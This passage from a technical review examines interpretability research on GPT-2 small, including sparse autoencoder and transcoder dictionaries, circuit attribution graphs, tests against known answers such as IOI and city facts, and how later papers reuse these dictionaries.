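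Some connections are clearly doubtful. The graph links a layer-11 latent for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 latent for "-self", and Yin and colleagues call this spurious, probably because such words occur in the same sentences. They describe another link, from hunger at layer 9 to eating at layer 10, as cause and effect. Hunger does cause people to eat, but that doesn't mean a hunger latent causes an eating latent to activate in a language model. The same graph also links eating at layer 8 to hunger at layer 9, so co-occurrence is a simpler explanation for both links.

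Yin and colleagues also ablated parts of their circuits, which performed about as well as those from an established method based on interventions. This tests each circuit as a whole, so it can't separate real connections from spurious ones. Yin and colleagues also chose their example paths partly because they were easy to interpret. Their method's main advantage is speed. On a benchmark of small models with known circuits, using the models' own components instead of latents, it was about as accurate as a leading alternative and took a third of the time. It is best used to suggest connections that researchers can check by setting the earlier latent to zero.

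### How faithful the graphs are

The transcoder's errors are the most obvious problem. Ge and colleagues' transcoders for layers 4 to 8 explain only 73% to 74% of the variance in the MLP layers' output. Their analysis removes the remainder before it looks for circuits, since nobody can interpret it. Dunefsky and colleagues measured what such errors do to two of their layer-8 latents when transcoders replace all the earlier MLP layers:

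| Latent and text | Original model | With transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 355, "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| 355, "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| 235, "He was caught" | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| 235, "He caught the ball" | 0.8 | 9.0 |

The citation latent loses more than half its activation but still doesn't respond to the comma. The errors distort latent 235 more. In the original model, it responds to "caught" almost only when the word is a participle. The transcoders lose most of that distinction, so a circuit made of their latents can't fully explain it.

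Later methods add the transcoders' errors to the graph as separate nodes. Shi and colleagues explain that the graph then reproduces the model exactly on its prompt, because these nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. Exact agreement is therefore not evidence of a good explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a stricter test, in which transcoders replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model without error corrections. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

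That test used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a further problem with them in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder represented a computation that took the model several steps as a sum of one-step computations with the same output. The blog post on the same work adds preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models. Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues used one transcoder per layer, which can't skip layers in this way, but the toy model still shows that a transcoder can match a model's output without matching the steps that produced it.

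Treating attention weights as fixed leaves out more of the explanation for some tasks than for others. It leaves out little in the greater-than task, where a head brings the year forward and the MLP layer does much of the computation. In IOI, the whole problem is choosing which name to attend to, so a graph with fixed attention would explain only that the model copied "Mary" because it was attending to "Mary". Ge and colleagues' IOI graphs are informative because they also trace the attention scores.

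Most of these graphs also describe a single prompt. The fixed products apply to every text, but the active latents differ from text to text, and Ge and colleagues accept that their circuits might not generalize. Li and Subramani measured this on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and checked how much of each circuit also appeared in at least half of the other circuits. With one of their two methods, the median share was 88.6% for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers but 3.9% for circuits of single neurons. The circuits of heads and layers were hardly specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of latents are neither consistent across examples nor specific to a task.

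Nobody has published a comparable count for GPT-2 small's latents. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether automatically found IOI circuits in GPT-2 carry over between the two name orders. Circuits with 5% of the model's connections scored between −0.25 and 0.20 for faithfulness, even on the name order used to find them. These scores are too low to show whether the two orders need different circuits. The greater-than analysis is stronger in this respect because it covers 100 prompts, although they all use the same sentence.

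### Whether the circuits can be joined

Circuits from different papers share almost no latents because the papers used different dictionaries. Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. each trained their own, and Yin et al. used OpenAI's. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) trained more transcoders for GPT-2 small as a baseline for a rival method. Some of these transcoders replace only the second half of the layer-8 MLP. Matching latents across dictionaries by direction would probably find only some of the corresponding pairs, because many transcoder latents in larger models change with the training seed.

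The papers do share the model's own components. Head 5.1 is the same head in Kissane and colleagues' work as in Ge and colleagues', so the results of one can be used to question the other. Findings about the "and" signal in IOI can also be connected through the heads and the words they attend to, even though the papers have no latents in common.

The attribution formula needs only a direction that one latent writes to the residual stream and a direction that another latent reads from it, so the two latents can come from different dictionaries. For example, one could calculate how much Ge and colleagues' attention latents contribute to the activations of Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder latents. To use Kissane and colleagues' attention latents instead, one would first have to multiply the latents' write directions by the matrix that converts the heads' outputs into the stream's 768 dimensions.

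Res-jb latents are harder to include in such a graph because they describe the whole residual stream, so using them as intermediate steps would count the same contributions twice. They can still serve as end points. For example, tracing back from the "cryptographic keys" latent at layer 8 could show which earlier transcoder latents activate it on "the keys", and whether anything besides the word itself contributes.

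## Tests against known answers

Nobody has a list of GPT-2 small's true features to compare a dictionary with. Some researchers instead choose a task whose variables they already know, such as which name appears twice in a sentence or which country a city is in. They then check whether a dictionary separates those variables.

### A dictionary built from the known variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used indirect object identification (IOI). Three variables describe an IOI prompt: the right name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For an activation $a$ on prompt $p$, they wrote

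$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{right name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts. The vector for each value of a variable is the average over prompts with that value, minus $\bar{a}$. They call this a supervised dictionary because it uses the known answers.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (1, 1) over all prompts. If they average (3, 1) when the right name is Mary and (1, 2) when it is Anna, the vector for Mary is (2, 0) and the vector for Anna is (0, 1). To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts (2, 0) from the activation and adds (0, 1).

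Makelov and colleagues computed such vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit, using 20,000 prompts. They compared each edit with copying the whole activation from a prompt that differed only in the edited variable. The two methods gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time in every case. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, because leaving the activation unchanged often gave the same prediction. For the other two variables, the result shows that a good sparse dictionary exists and that an autoencoder could in principle find it.

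The supervised vectors also showed that, in name mover head 10.0, attention shifts away from both names and the names' order determines which one is selected. In the other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, attention doesn't shift away from the correct name. The first name in these templates is always the one before "and", so the order variable also fits Kissane and colleagues' account of the positional signal.

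### How close the autoencoders came

Makelov and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for the same heads instead of using a shared release. They trained one set, with 1,024 latents, on IOI prompts and the other, with 8,192 latents, on 250 million activations from OpenWebText.

The first test checked whether the reconstructions contain the information the task requires. If they do, replacing activations with their reconstructions should preserve the logit difference, and leaving only the reconstruction error should lower it as much as replacing the activations with their average. For example, if the logit difference is normally 3.3, but is 0.3 with the average and 0.9 with only the error, the score for removal is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3), or 0.8.

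In the editing test, a search chose a few latents to remove and a few to add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the altered prompt. The search could choose different latents for each prompt and did not take into account what the latents seemed to mean.

| Test | Supervised | Trained on IOI prompts | Trained on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | good | clearly worse, but usable | worse again |
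| Latents changed per edit | one removed, one added | up to 6 | often 32 or more |
| Success of edits | over 80% agreement | works for the order, slightly for the right name | little effect without large changes |

Edits with the web-text autoencoders often replaced nearly the whole reconstruction, and a change that large would alter the output with almost any dictionary. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained IOI autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary IOI autoencoders but about as well as the web-text ones. That is a poor result for general-purpose dictionaries, although the baseline had the advantage of an encoder trained on the task.

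The latents were easier to interpret than to use for editing. To score a description such as "the right name is Mary", Makelov and colleagues combined precision, the share of a latent's active prompts that fit the description, with recall, the share of fitting prompts on which it is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Many latents scored well in both sets, and they matched what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads. For example, duplicate token heads had latents for the repeated name, and name mover outputs had latents for the correct name. One latent was active when the correct name began with E and, on ordinary web text, just before words beginning with E. With the IOI autoencoders, keeping only latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

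The autoencoders also systematically missed some information that the model uses. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the right name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Autoencoders trained on these queries often found a latent for nearly every right name, but never for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names. A wide search over dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties didn't help. Makelov and colleagues call this failure occlusion. The vectors for right names are slightly longer than those for repeated names, and when they shrank the longer vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. A researcher who looked only at the latents could wrongly conclude that the head ignores the repeated name.

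The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. These latents were more similar across seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so they don't seem to be just noise from training.

### A more favourable verdict with better autoencoders

Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their autoencoders much. In the follow-up post *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov tuned them more thoroughly and found that autoencoders trained on IOI data worked nearly as well for editing as the supervised dictionary. Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, consistently beat standard ones. TopK autoencoders beat gated ones in most cases. Sparsity was a better predictor of good edits than loss recovered.

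A 2024 workshop paper states the new conclusion in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. In the 2025 conference version of the original paper, Makelov and colleagues likewise describe Gated and TopK autoencoders as competitive with supervised features. Citing only the first version would make autoencoders look worse than they are.

The post's autoencoders were trained on IOI prompts, however, so its result shows that the method can find the known variables when the training data contain little else. Res-jb and the other shared dictionaries were trained on general text, where such prompts are rare, so the weak results for web-text autoencoders are the closer comparison.

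### Separating a city's country from its continent

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested shared sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They asked whether one can change the country GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For example, if the model reads "Toronto" but some of its latents are set to their values for "Tokyo", it should complete "Toronto is a city in the country of" with "Japan" while still placing Toronto in North America.

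The test comes from the RAVEL benchmark. Chaudhary and Geiger kept 40 cities that are single tokens and for which GPT-2 small gives the correct country and continent when the prompt includes five examples. Pairing every city with every city, including itself, gives 1,600 swaps for each attribute. They trained a mask to select which latents to swap, using the same selection for all cities, and tested it on the 20% of pairs they had set aside. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for the attribute that should change and one for the attribute that shouldn't.

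The baseline was the same kind of mask applied to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls neurons. The upper reference point was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the stream for this task.

| What the mask selects from | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
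| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Coordinates of the stream | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI (TopK) | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| res-jb | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Braun and colleagues, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Braun and colleagues, with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Only OpenAI's dictionaries match the baseline, and DAS scores well above everything else. DAS had an easier task, because it learned from the correct answers and the test pairs involved the same 40 cities. Still, its score shows that GPT-2 small's activations contain separate directions for the two facts, at least for these cities.

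The baseline probably barely separates country from continent. At layer 1, the mask for changing the country copied 89% of the coordinates. The country was then right 96% of the time, but the continent only 46% of the time. Copying the entire vector should produce the same pattern, because the continent stays right only when both cities share one. The mask for changing the continent copied just 12% of the coordinates and got the country right 97% of the time and the continent 48% of the time, which is about what copying nothing would produce. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, copying everything and copying nothing both score about 73. OpenAI's dictionaries score about the same, with similar accuracies, so they probably don't separate the facts much either.

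Any dictionary with good reconstructions could copy everything or nothing, so scores well below 73 need another explanation. The obvious candidate is damage from the reconstruction. With res-jb at layer 1, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities even without any swaps, compared with 95% with OpenAI's dictionary. But Bloom's own figures show only a small rise in average loss in the early layers. Either particular facts can be seriously damaged while average loss barely rises, or something went wrong in this test. The layer numbering is worth checking, because Chaudhary and Geiger read the stream after each layer, so their layer 1 corresponds to layer 2 of res-jb. Using the wrong dictionary could cause this kind of damage.

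In the table of results, the version by Braun and colleagues that also matches later layers keeps 1% of city knowledge at layer 1 after reconstruction. Yet swapping latents in the same dictionary led to the right country 86% of the time. That shouldn't be possible if reconstruction destroys the model's knowledge, so I would not rely on either number without a rerun.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds evidence that this kind of test mostly measures reconstruction. Across autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, RAVEL scores had a rank correlation of 0.971 with how well reconstruction preserved the model's loss. The low scores of res-jb are therefore a reason not to use its reconstructions for facts about cities, but weak evidence about whether its latents mix country and continent.

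Latents may well mix different facts about a city. If a dictionary has one latent for each city, swapping that latent changes every fact about the city, and no mask over latents can separate them. One would have to edit the parts of a latent, as Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues did when they changed Tokyo's language but not its country.

### What the failure audit measured

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used known answers to search res-jb for latents that distinguish prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong from those it gets right, rather than to test whether a dictionary contains certain variables. The search led them to latent 17,491, the "cryptographic keys" latent.

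They generated 300 IOI prompts from 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence templates. They let the model write three tokens and counted the answer as correct if the first word was the right name. It was correct on 239 prompts and wrong on 61. For each prompt, they averaged the activations of the 24,576 layer-8 latents over the last three tokens, then compared the two groups using

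$$d = \frac{\text{mean on failures} - \text{mean on successes}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

After a strict correction for the number of tests, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes. Latent 17,491 ranked first ($d = 2.93$), with a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

Prompts with "the keys", the object that activates this latent, had a failure rate of 93.3% (42 of 45), compared with 7.5% for the other prompts. No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that "keys" activates a direction for encryption, which then interferes with choosing the name. They tested this with three controls.

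In the first test, the ablation reduced the number of correct answers on these 45 prompts from three (6.7%) to two (4.4%). Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change. The cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several latents together.

The second control compared the dictionary with the raw residual stream by training simple classifiers to predict failure and measuring their AUC. AUC is the probability that a random failed prompt gets a higher score than a random successful one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

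| Input to the classifier | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| latent 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| top 10 latents | 0.837 |
| top 100 latents | 0.927 |
| all 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| raw residual stream | 0.929 |

The dictionary gave no real advantage for prediction. Latent 17,491 also seems to add nothing to the word "keys", since its score is almost exactly that of a rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys". That rule catches 42 of 61 failures and correctly passes 236 of 239 successes, for an AUC of (42/61 + 236/239)/2, or 0.838.

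The third control compared five random seeds. Latent 17,491 came first only once, latent 7,536 twice, and latents 10,960 and 19,149 once each. I find this less damaging than it sounds, because the other three had $d$ values of 2.78 to 2.90 in the original run, close enough to latent 17,491's 2.93 for a small change in the prompts to reorder them. The result shows that the top rank means little when many latents respond to the same word.

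The method also made it likely that a latent for "keys" would rank first. In a prompt ending "gave the keys to", the last three tokens include "keys". When failures cluster on one object, latents for that object will separate the groups whether or not they contribute to the failures. Measuring activations only at the final "to" would be a better way to look for a cause.

### Does the model choose the wrong name?

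The behavioural finding is much stronger than the mechanistic one. The failures on "the keys" recurred with every seed, so the objects that IOI studies usually treat as interchangeable are clearly not. It would be sensible to report accuracy separately for each object.

When GPT-2 small fails, it may still rank the right name above the wrong one. On Makelov and colleagues' test prompts, it gave the right name about 91% of the time, but the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one about 99% of the time. They explain that another token can have a higher logit than both names. After "gave the keys to", the word "the" is a natural continuation, as in "the keys to the house", but Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring would count it as a failure. In that case, the IOI circuit could be working normally while the model predicts a different kind of sentence.

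I think this is more likely than confusion with encryption, but it needs checking. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's predictions, so anyone can count how many of the 42 wrong answers are names. If the logit difference between the two names is as large on those prompts as on others, there is no failure of name selection to explain.

Without the 45 prompts about keys, little is left to explain with the dictionary. Only 19 failures remain, five latents pass the significance test, and the largest $d$ is about 1.40. In the full set, latent 10,036, labelled as being about granting or offering things, was more active on successes than on failures (2.75 compared with 1.19). This fits the task, since its sentences are about giving, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't ablate the latent or connect it to the known heads.

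### Five criteria for a whole dictionary

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) bases its evaluation on the properties of an ideal dictionary instead of on a particular task. In an ideal dictionary, each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent. The dictionary also covers all the concepts, has no unused latents and activates only a few at a time. The evaluation covers more than 600 autoencoders, including 150 for GPT-2 small. Of the GPT-2 small autoencoders, 96 are OpenAI's, in two sizes for four sites in each of the 12 layers. The researchers trained the other 54 themselves on the output of a middle MLP layer. They did not include res-jb.

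Its main new idea is to give more attention to latents that account for more of the activation. The dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. The evaluation ranks latents by average dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. A language model describes each latent in at most 15 words, then uses the description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

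The descriptions led to the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small, but it was in the same direction in 65.2% of the autoencoders. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At the median, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

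Some near-duplicate latents seem to split one direction between different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" or "whose". They are rarely active together, but adding either one to the residual stream changes the next-token predictions in much the same way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this sharding. A circuit that includes only one of the latents would make the model's use of that direction look more specific than it is.

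These results pool several models, and only about a quarter of the autoencoders are for GPT-2 small, so they don't support a conclusion about that model alone. In one finding that does concern GPT-2 small directly, the sparser of the 54 newly trained dictionaries concentrated more of their activation in a few latents in 17 of 18 combinations of size and type.

However, the comparison between types of autoencoder lists OpenAI's 96 dictionaries as standard ReLU autoencoders, although OpenAI trained them with TopK. They make up nearly half of the ReLU group. The gap between dominant and other latents was 1.1 percentage points for that group and 5.1 for TopK, and moving the 96 dictionaries to the TopK group could change both numbers. If the evaluation also ran them without the TopK step, they would have had many more active latents than OpenAI intended.

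In the only part of the evaluation with known answers, the researchers generated artificial activations from 128 concepts and trained 105 autoencoders on them. In 71 of the autoencoders, the dominant latents matched a single concept significantly less clearly than the other latents did. This suggests that the gap in the real dictionaries isn't due only to the language model that wrote and tested the descriptions.

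### What each yardstick assumes

The four tests use different definitions of success, which explains part of the disagreement between them.

| Test | What counts as success | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised IOI dictionary | changing a few latents changes one variable | the three chosen variables are the right way to describe the task |
| City facts | one fixed set of latents changes one fact for all cities | cities share latents for their country or continent |
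| Failure audit | a latent distinguishes wrong answers from right ones and affects them | a first word other than the right name is a failure at IOI |
| Atomic units | short descriptions work and few latents are near-duplicates | each concept should have one latent, and larger activations matter more |

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption. A dictionary could represent a name as a gender plus a small correction, or as the sum of two latents that each cover a few names. Either would allow fairly precise edits but could score badly in a direct comparison with the supervised vectors. They think their autoencoders learned something like the second, so their editing test searches for whichever latents work for each prompt. The city test is stricter because one mask has to work for every city.

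The last assumption in the table seems the weakest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes dominant latents as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only activation. Braun and colleagues found hundreds of latents in GPT-2 small that help describe variation but have almost no effect on the output. Ranking latents by how much ablating them changes the output would test the claim more directly, although unstable latents can distort that ranking too.

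Which type of autoencoder looks best also depends on the measure. TopK did best at editing IOI prompts, and OpenAI's TopK dictionaries did best on the city facts. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, TopK latents recurred less often across training runs than latents from a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the method Bloom used for res-jb. The evidence therefore favours TopK for changing what GPT-2 small does, and the older method for results about individual latents that another training run should reproduce.

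## What later papers took from the dictionaries and from each other

One test of durable knowledge is whether later work relies on it. Later papers can reuse a dictionary's weights, reuse a method, or build on a finding about the model. Reusing weights mainly shows that a release is convenient, and reusing a method shows that other researchers expect it to work. A finding is tested only when a later paper builds on it.

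### Dictionaries as teachers

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* uses res-jb and OpenAI's TopK dictionaries as teachers. Each new autoencoder starts as a copy of an existing one and then trains further with a different encoder function. If $h$ is a latent's value before the nonlinear step, its activation becomes

$$z = C_{\text{out}}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(h/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(h/C_{\text{in}})}\right),$$

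where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ set the scale. All latents share this function, so it adds only 20 trainable numbers. If $P(t) = t$, $Q(t) = 1$ and the two scales are equal, the function is a ReLU, so training can start from an exact copy of res-jb. The function can then change shape. On Pythia, it developed a jump near zero, which offsets the L1 penalty's tendency to make activations too small.

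The table shows how much GPT-2 small's loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the residual stream before a given layer. The first column of results gives Bloom's published figures minus the normal loss of 3.3.

| Layer | Bloom, 2024 | Same dictionary, measured again in 2026 | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.124 | 0.073 |
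| 8 | 0.15 | 0.156 | 0.102 |
| 11 | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.168 |

The new measurements agree well with Bloom's, including the odd peak at layer 3. The peak disappears after further training, so it probably came from Bloom's training run and not from GPT-2 small, but the general increase with depth remains. At layer 3, further training reduced the squared error by only 4% and the added loss by 64%, another sign that squared error is a poor guide to how much a reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

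Neuronpedia's labels for res-jb may not apply to the improved dictionaries. Further training can change every weight, and at layer 6 about 8% of the latents were no longer active on the test text. The paper doesn't check whether the remaining latents keep their meanings. A control on Pythia suggests that most of the gain comes from the new function rather than from extra training, but the paper has no such control for GPT-2 small.

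### Dictionaries as baselines

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) compares res-jb and an OpenAI dictionary with a new autoencoder that first applies a learned linear transformation to the activation. It then uses the same direction to detect a latent and to reconstruct its contribution, whereas an ordinary autoencoder learns a separate direction for each.

They compared the dictionaries by probing. For each pair of text categories, they selected the few latents whose average activations differed most and trained a simple classifier on them. The new autoencoders beat both older dictionaries on the tasks from SAEBench, but only marginally on a broader collection of datasets. The results help someone choose a dictionary for classifying text, but they don't identify a particular latent or add to what is known about how GPT-2 small works.

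### Dictionaries as objects of study

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, asked whether an autoencoder still works after its language model has lost half of its weights. They scored each weight in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ measures how large the weight's input is over a sample of text, and removed the low-scoring ones. They then pruned the autoencoders as well. For the residual stream, they could remove up to 90% of an autoencoder's weights with only a slight increase in reconstruction loss on the compressed model.

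Reconstruction loss is a weak test here because nearly all of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer lies along one direction. A pruned autoencoder could lose much of the information in the other directions and still score well. Gupte and colleagues ran a wider set of tests only on Gemma-2-2B.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how often the latents in OpenAI's released autoencoders are active. When ranked from most to least common, their frequencies roughly follow

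$$\text{frequency} \propto \frac{1}{(r + \beta)^{\alpha}},$$

where $r$ is the rank. For residual streams of GPT-2 small's size, $\alpha$ is about 1.0 and $\beta$ about 6.8, so the most common latent is active about 14 times as often as the 100th. Latents beyond about rank 20,000 don't fit the curve well. Ayonrinde suggests that the rarest ones get too little training and are on their way to becoming dead, and designed an extra loss term to revive them. The measurement led to a new way of training dictionaries, but the curve may reflect how OpenAI trained its autoencoders as much as what GPT-2 small represents.

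### A search for narrative latents

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's dictionaries for all 12 layers to look for latents related to storytelling. They defined a passage's narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5, of its characters, its sequence of events and the world it creates. They selected latents whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In GPT-2 small, 695 latents qualified, about 0.2% of the total.

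Language models had rated the passages used to select the latents. For the test, Liu and colleagues used 394 other passages that people had rated, and ablated all 695 latents at once. The resulting rise in loss correlated with narrativity at 0.83, compared with 0.01 for random sets of 695 latents. This shows that GPT-2 small's predictions depend on at least some of the selected latents.

However, the way the latents were selected makes this pattern likely. Latents that are more active on stories contribute more to the residual stream on that text, so removing them should do more damage there. A stricter control would ablate latents that are just as active on stories for a more mundane reason, such as responding to past-tense verbs. The dictionaries also had no clear advantage over neurons in this test, since the same procedure with 2,534 MLP neurons gave a correlation of 0.84.

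Liu and colleagues tested the effect on generated stories only in Gemma and Llama, because GPT-2 small's output was too incoherent. Their GPT-2 small result therefore shows only that a large set of latents matters more for predicting stories than for other text. It doesn't explain what the individual latents do.

### A decomposition without an autoencoder

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) decomposes the same residual stream with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical statistical method. The values along a random direction mix many influences and roughly follow a bell curve. A direction that responds to one thing should have values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few. Excess kurtosis, which measures this difference, is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a direction with the value 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

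ICA first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then rotates the axes to make the values along them as unlike a bell curve as possible. It gives at most 768 components per layer in GPT-2 small, compared with res-jb's 24,576 latents, so it can't give each feature its own component if the model represents more than 768. Each component can take positive or negative values, which may need different labels.

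Liu and Han labelled 50 random components from GPT-2 small by hand and were highly confident about 44 of them. They tested labels with sentences written for the purpose. A layer-10 component for video-game language scored 21.5 on a sentence about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with similar wording about leaving before dinner. Such a test can show that a label is wrong, which a list of the component's highest-scoring examples often can't.

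Many ICA directions align with sparse autoencoder directions, but some don't closely match any single latent. Neuronpedia added the ICA components in November 2026, so researchers can now look for a res-jb direction in a decomposition that doesn't use an L1 penalty. Layer 8 of res-jb corresponds to layer 7 of the ICA components, because res-jb reads the residual stream before each layer and Liu and Han read it after.

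### Few papers start from an earlier finding

The table lists a sample of 12 studies that used released dictionaries for GPT-2 small. "Tool" means the study used the dictionary to investigate the model, and "object" means the dictionary was the study's main subject.

| Study | Dictionary and layer | Role | Earlier finding it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurnee | res-jb, all layers | object | none |
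| Balcells and colleagues | res-jb, all layers | tool | none |
| Engels, Michaud and colleagues | res-jb, layer 7 | tool | none |
| Kissane and colleagues | their own attention set; res-jb | tool | the IOI circuit |
| Leask and colleagues | feature splitting, layer 8 | object | none |
| Lee and Heimersheim | Braun and colleagues, layer 6 | object | Gurnee's result on reconstruction errors |
| Ayonrinde | OpenAI | object | none |
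| Gupte and colleagues | from SAELens, release not named | object | none |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | res-jb, layer 8 | tool | that GPT-2 small can do IOI |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | res-jb, all layers; OpenAI, layer 6 | teacher | none |
| Noroozi and colleagues | res-jb, layer 7; OpenAI, layer 8 | baseline | none |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenAI, all layers | tool | none |

Nine of the 12 papers would make sense without any earlier published finding about GPT-2 small. Two of the other three rely on Wang and colleagues' 2022 work on IOI, which predates all of these dictionaries. The third is by Dunefsky and colleagues, who trained their own transcoders but also started from an older result, the greater-than circuit.

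Lee and Heimersheim's study is the clearest case of one dictionary study building on another. They tested Gurnee's claim that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful against a better baseline and found that most of the effect disappeared. But that claim concerns the dictionaries more than GPT-2 small. Huang and Hahn came closest to testing an earlier finding about the model, the role of "and" in IOI, but their experiment couldn't separate that role from the order of the names.

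Such tests may be more common than the sample suggests. It contains only papers that used a released dictionary, so it would miss a paper that tested a finding by other means, as Huang and Hahn did.

Later papers have reused the methods from this work more widely than its findings. Researchers have since used meta-autoencoders to compare dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and transcoders to trace circuits in much larger models. This reuse is evidence that GPT-2 small is a good model for developing methods, but it adds little to our knowledge of GPT-2 small itself.

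### Why the results are hard to combine

The simplest obstacle is that the same layer number can refer to different points in the stream. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports results for two GPT-2 small dictionaries at "layer 6", but they come from releases that read the stream one layer apart. Noroozi and colleagues use dictionaries for layers 7 and 8 that are actually two layers apart. Gupte and colleagues read the stream after each layer and don't name the release they pruned, so readers can't tell from the description which latents they studied.

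Reported values vary even for basic statistics. Noroozi and colleagues give the L0 of res-jb at layer 7 as 62 in one place and 54 in another, while Bloom reported 57 and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* gives 59. Differences in the test text could explain some of this variation. The variation matters little for a broad comparison, but more for one that depends on giving both dictionaries the same number of active latents.

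Latent index numbers also don't correspond across releases. The 695 narrative latents are from OpenAI's dictionaries, so checking whether res-jb has them too would require matching directions or repeating the whole selection. Matching would miss cases where a single latent in one dictionary corresponds to several in the other.

Papers that reuse the dictionaries don't always repeat the warnings that came with them. OpenAI trained its residual-stream dictionaries on contexts of 64 tokens. The median passage in the narrative study's dataset has 104 words, and Liu and colleagues cut texts only at GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens. Much of their evidence therefore comes from positions beyond those used to train the dictionaries. This may not have changed the result, but they could easily have checked by comparing it with results from passages cut to 64 tokens.

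Labels cause similar trouble. Liu and colleagues took the labels for their latents from Neuronpedia, and one of the GPT-2 small latents most strongly associated with narrativity has a label about full stops and commas. Either the latent responds to punctuation, which differs between stories and legal contracts, or the label doesn't describe what the latent does. A classifier given only the labels could predict, though not well, whether a latent was most closely related to characters, events or setting, with an average F1 score of 0.53 compared with 0.33 for guessing.

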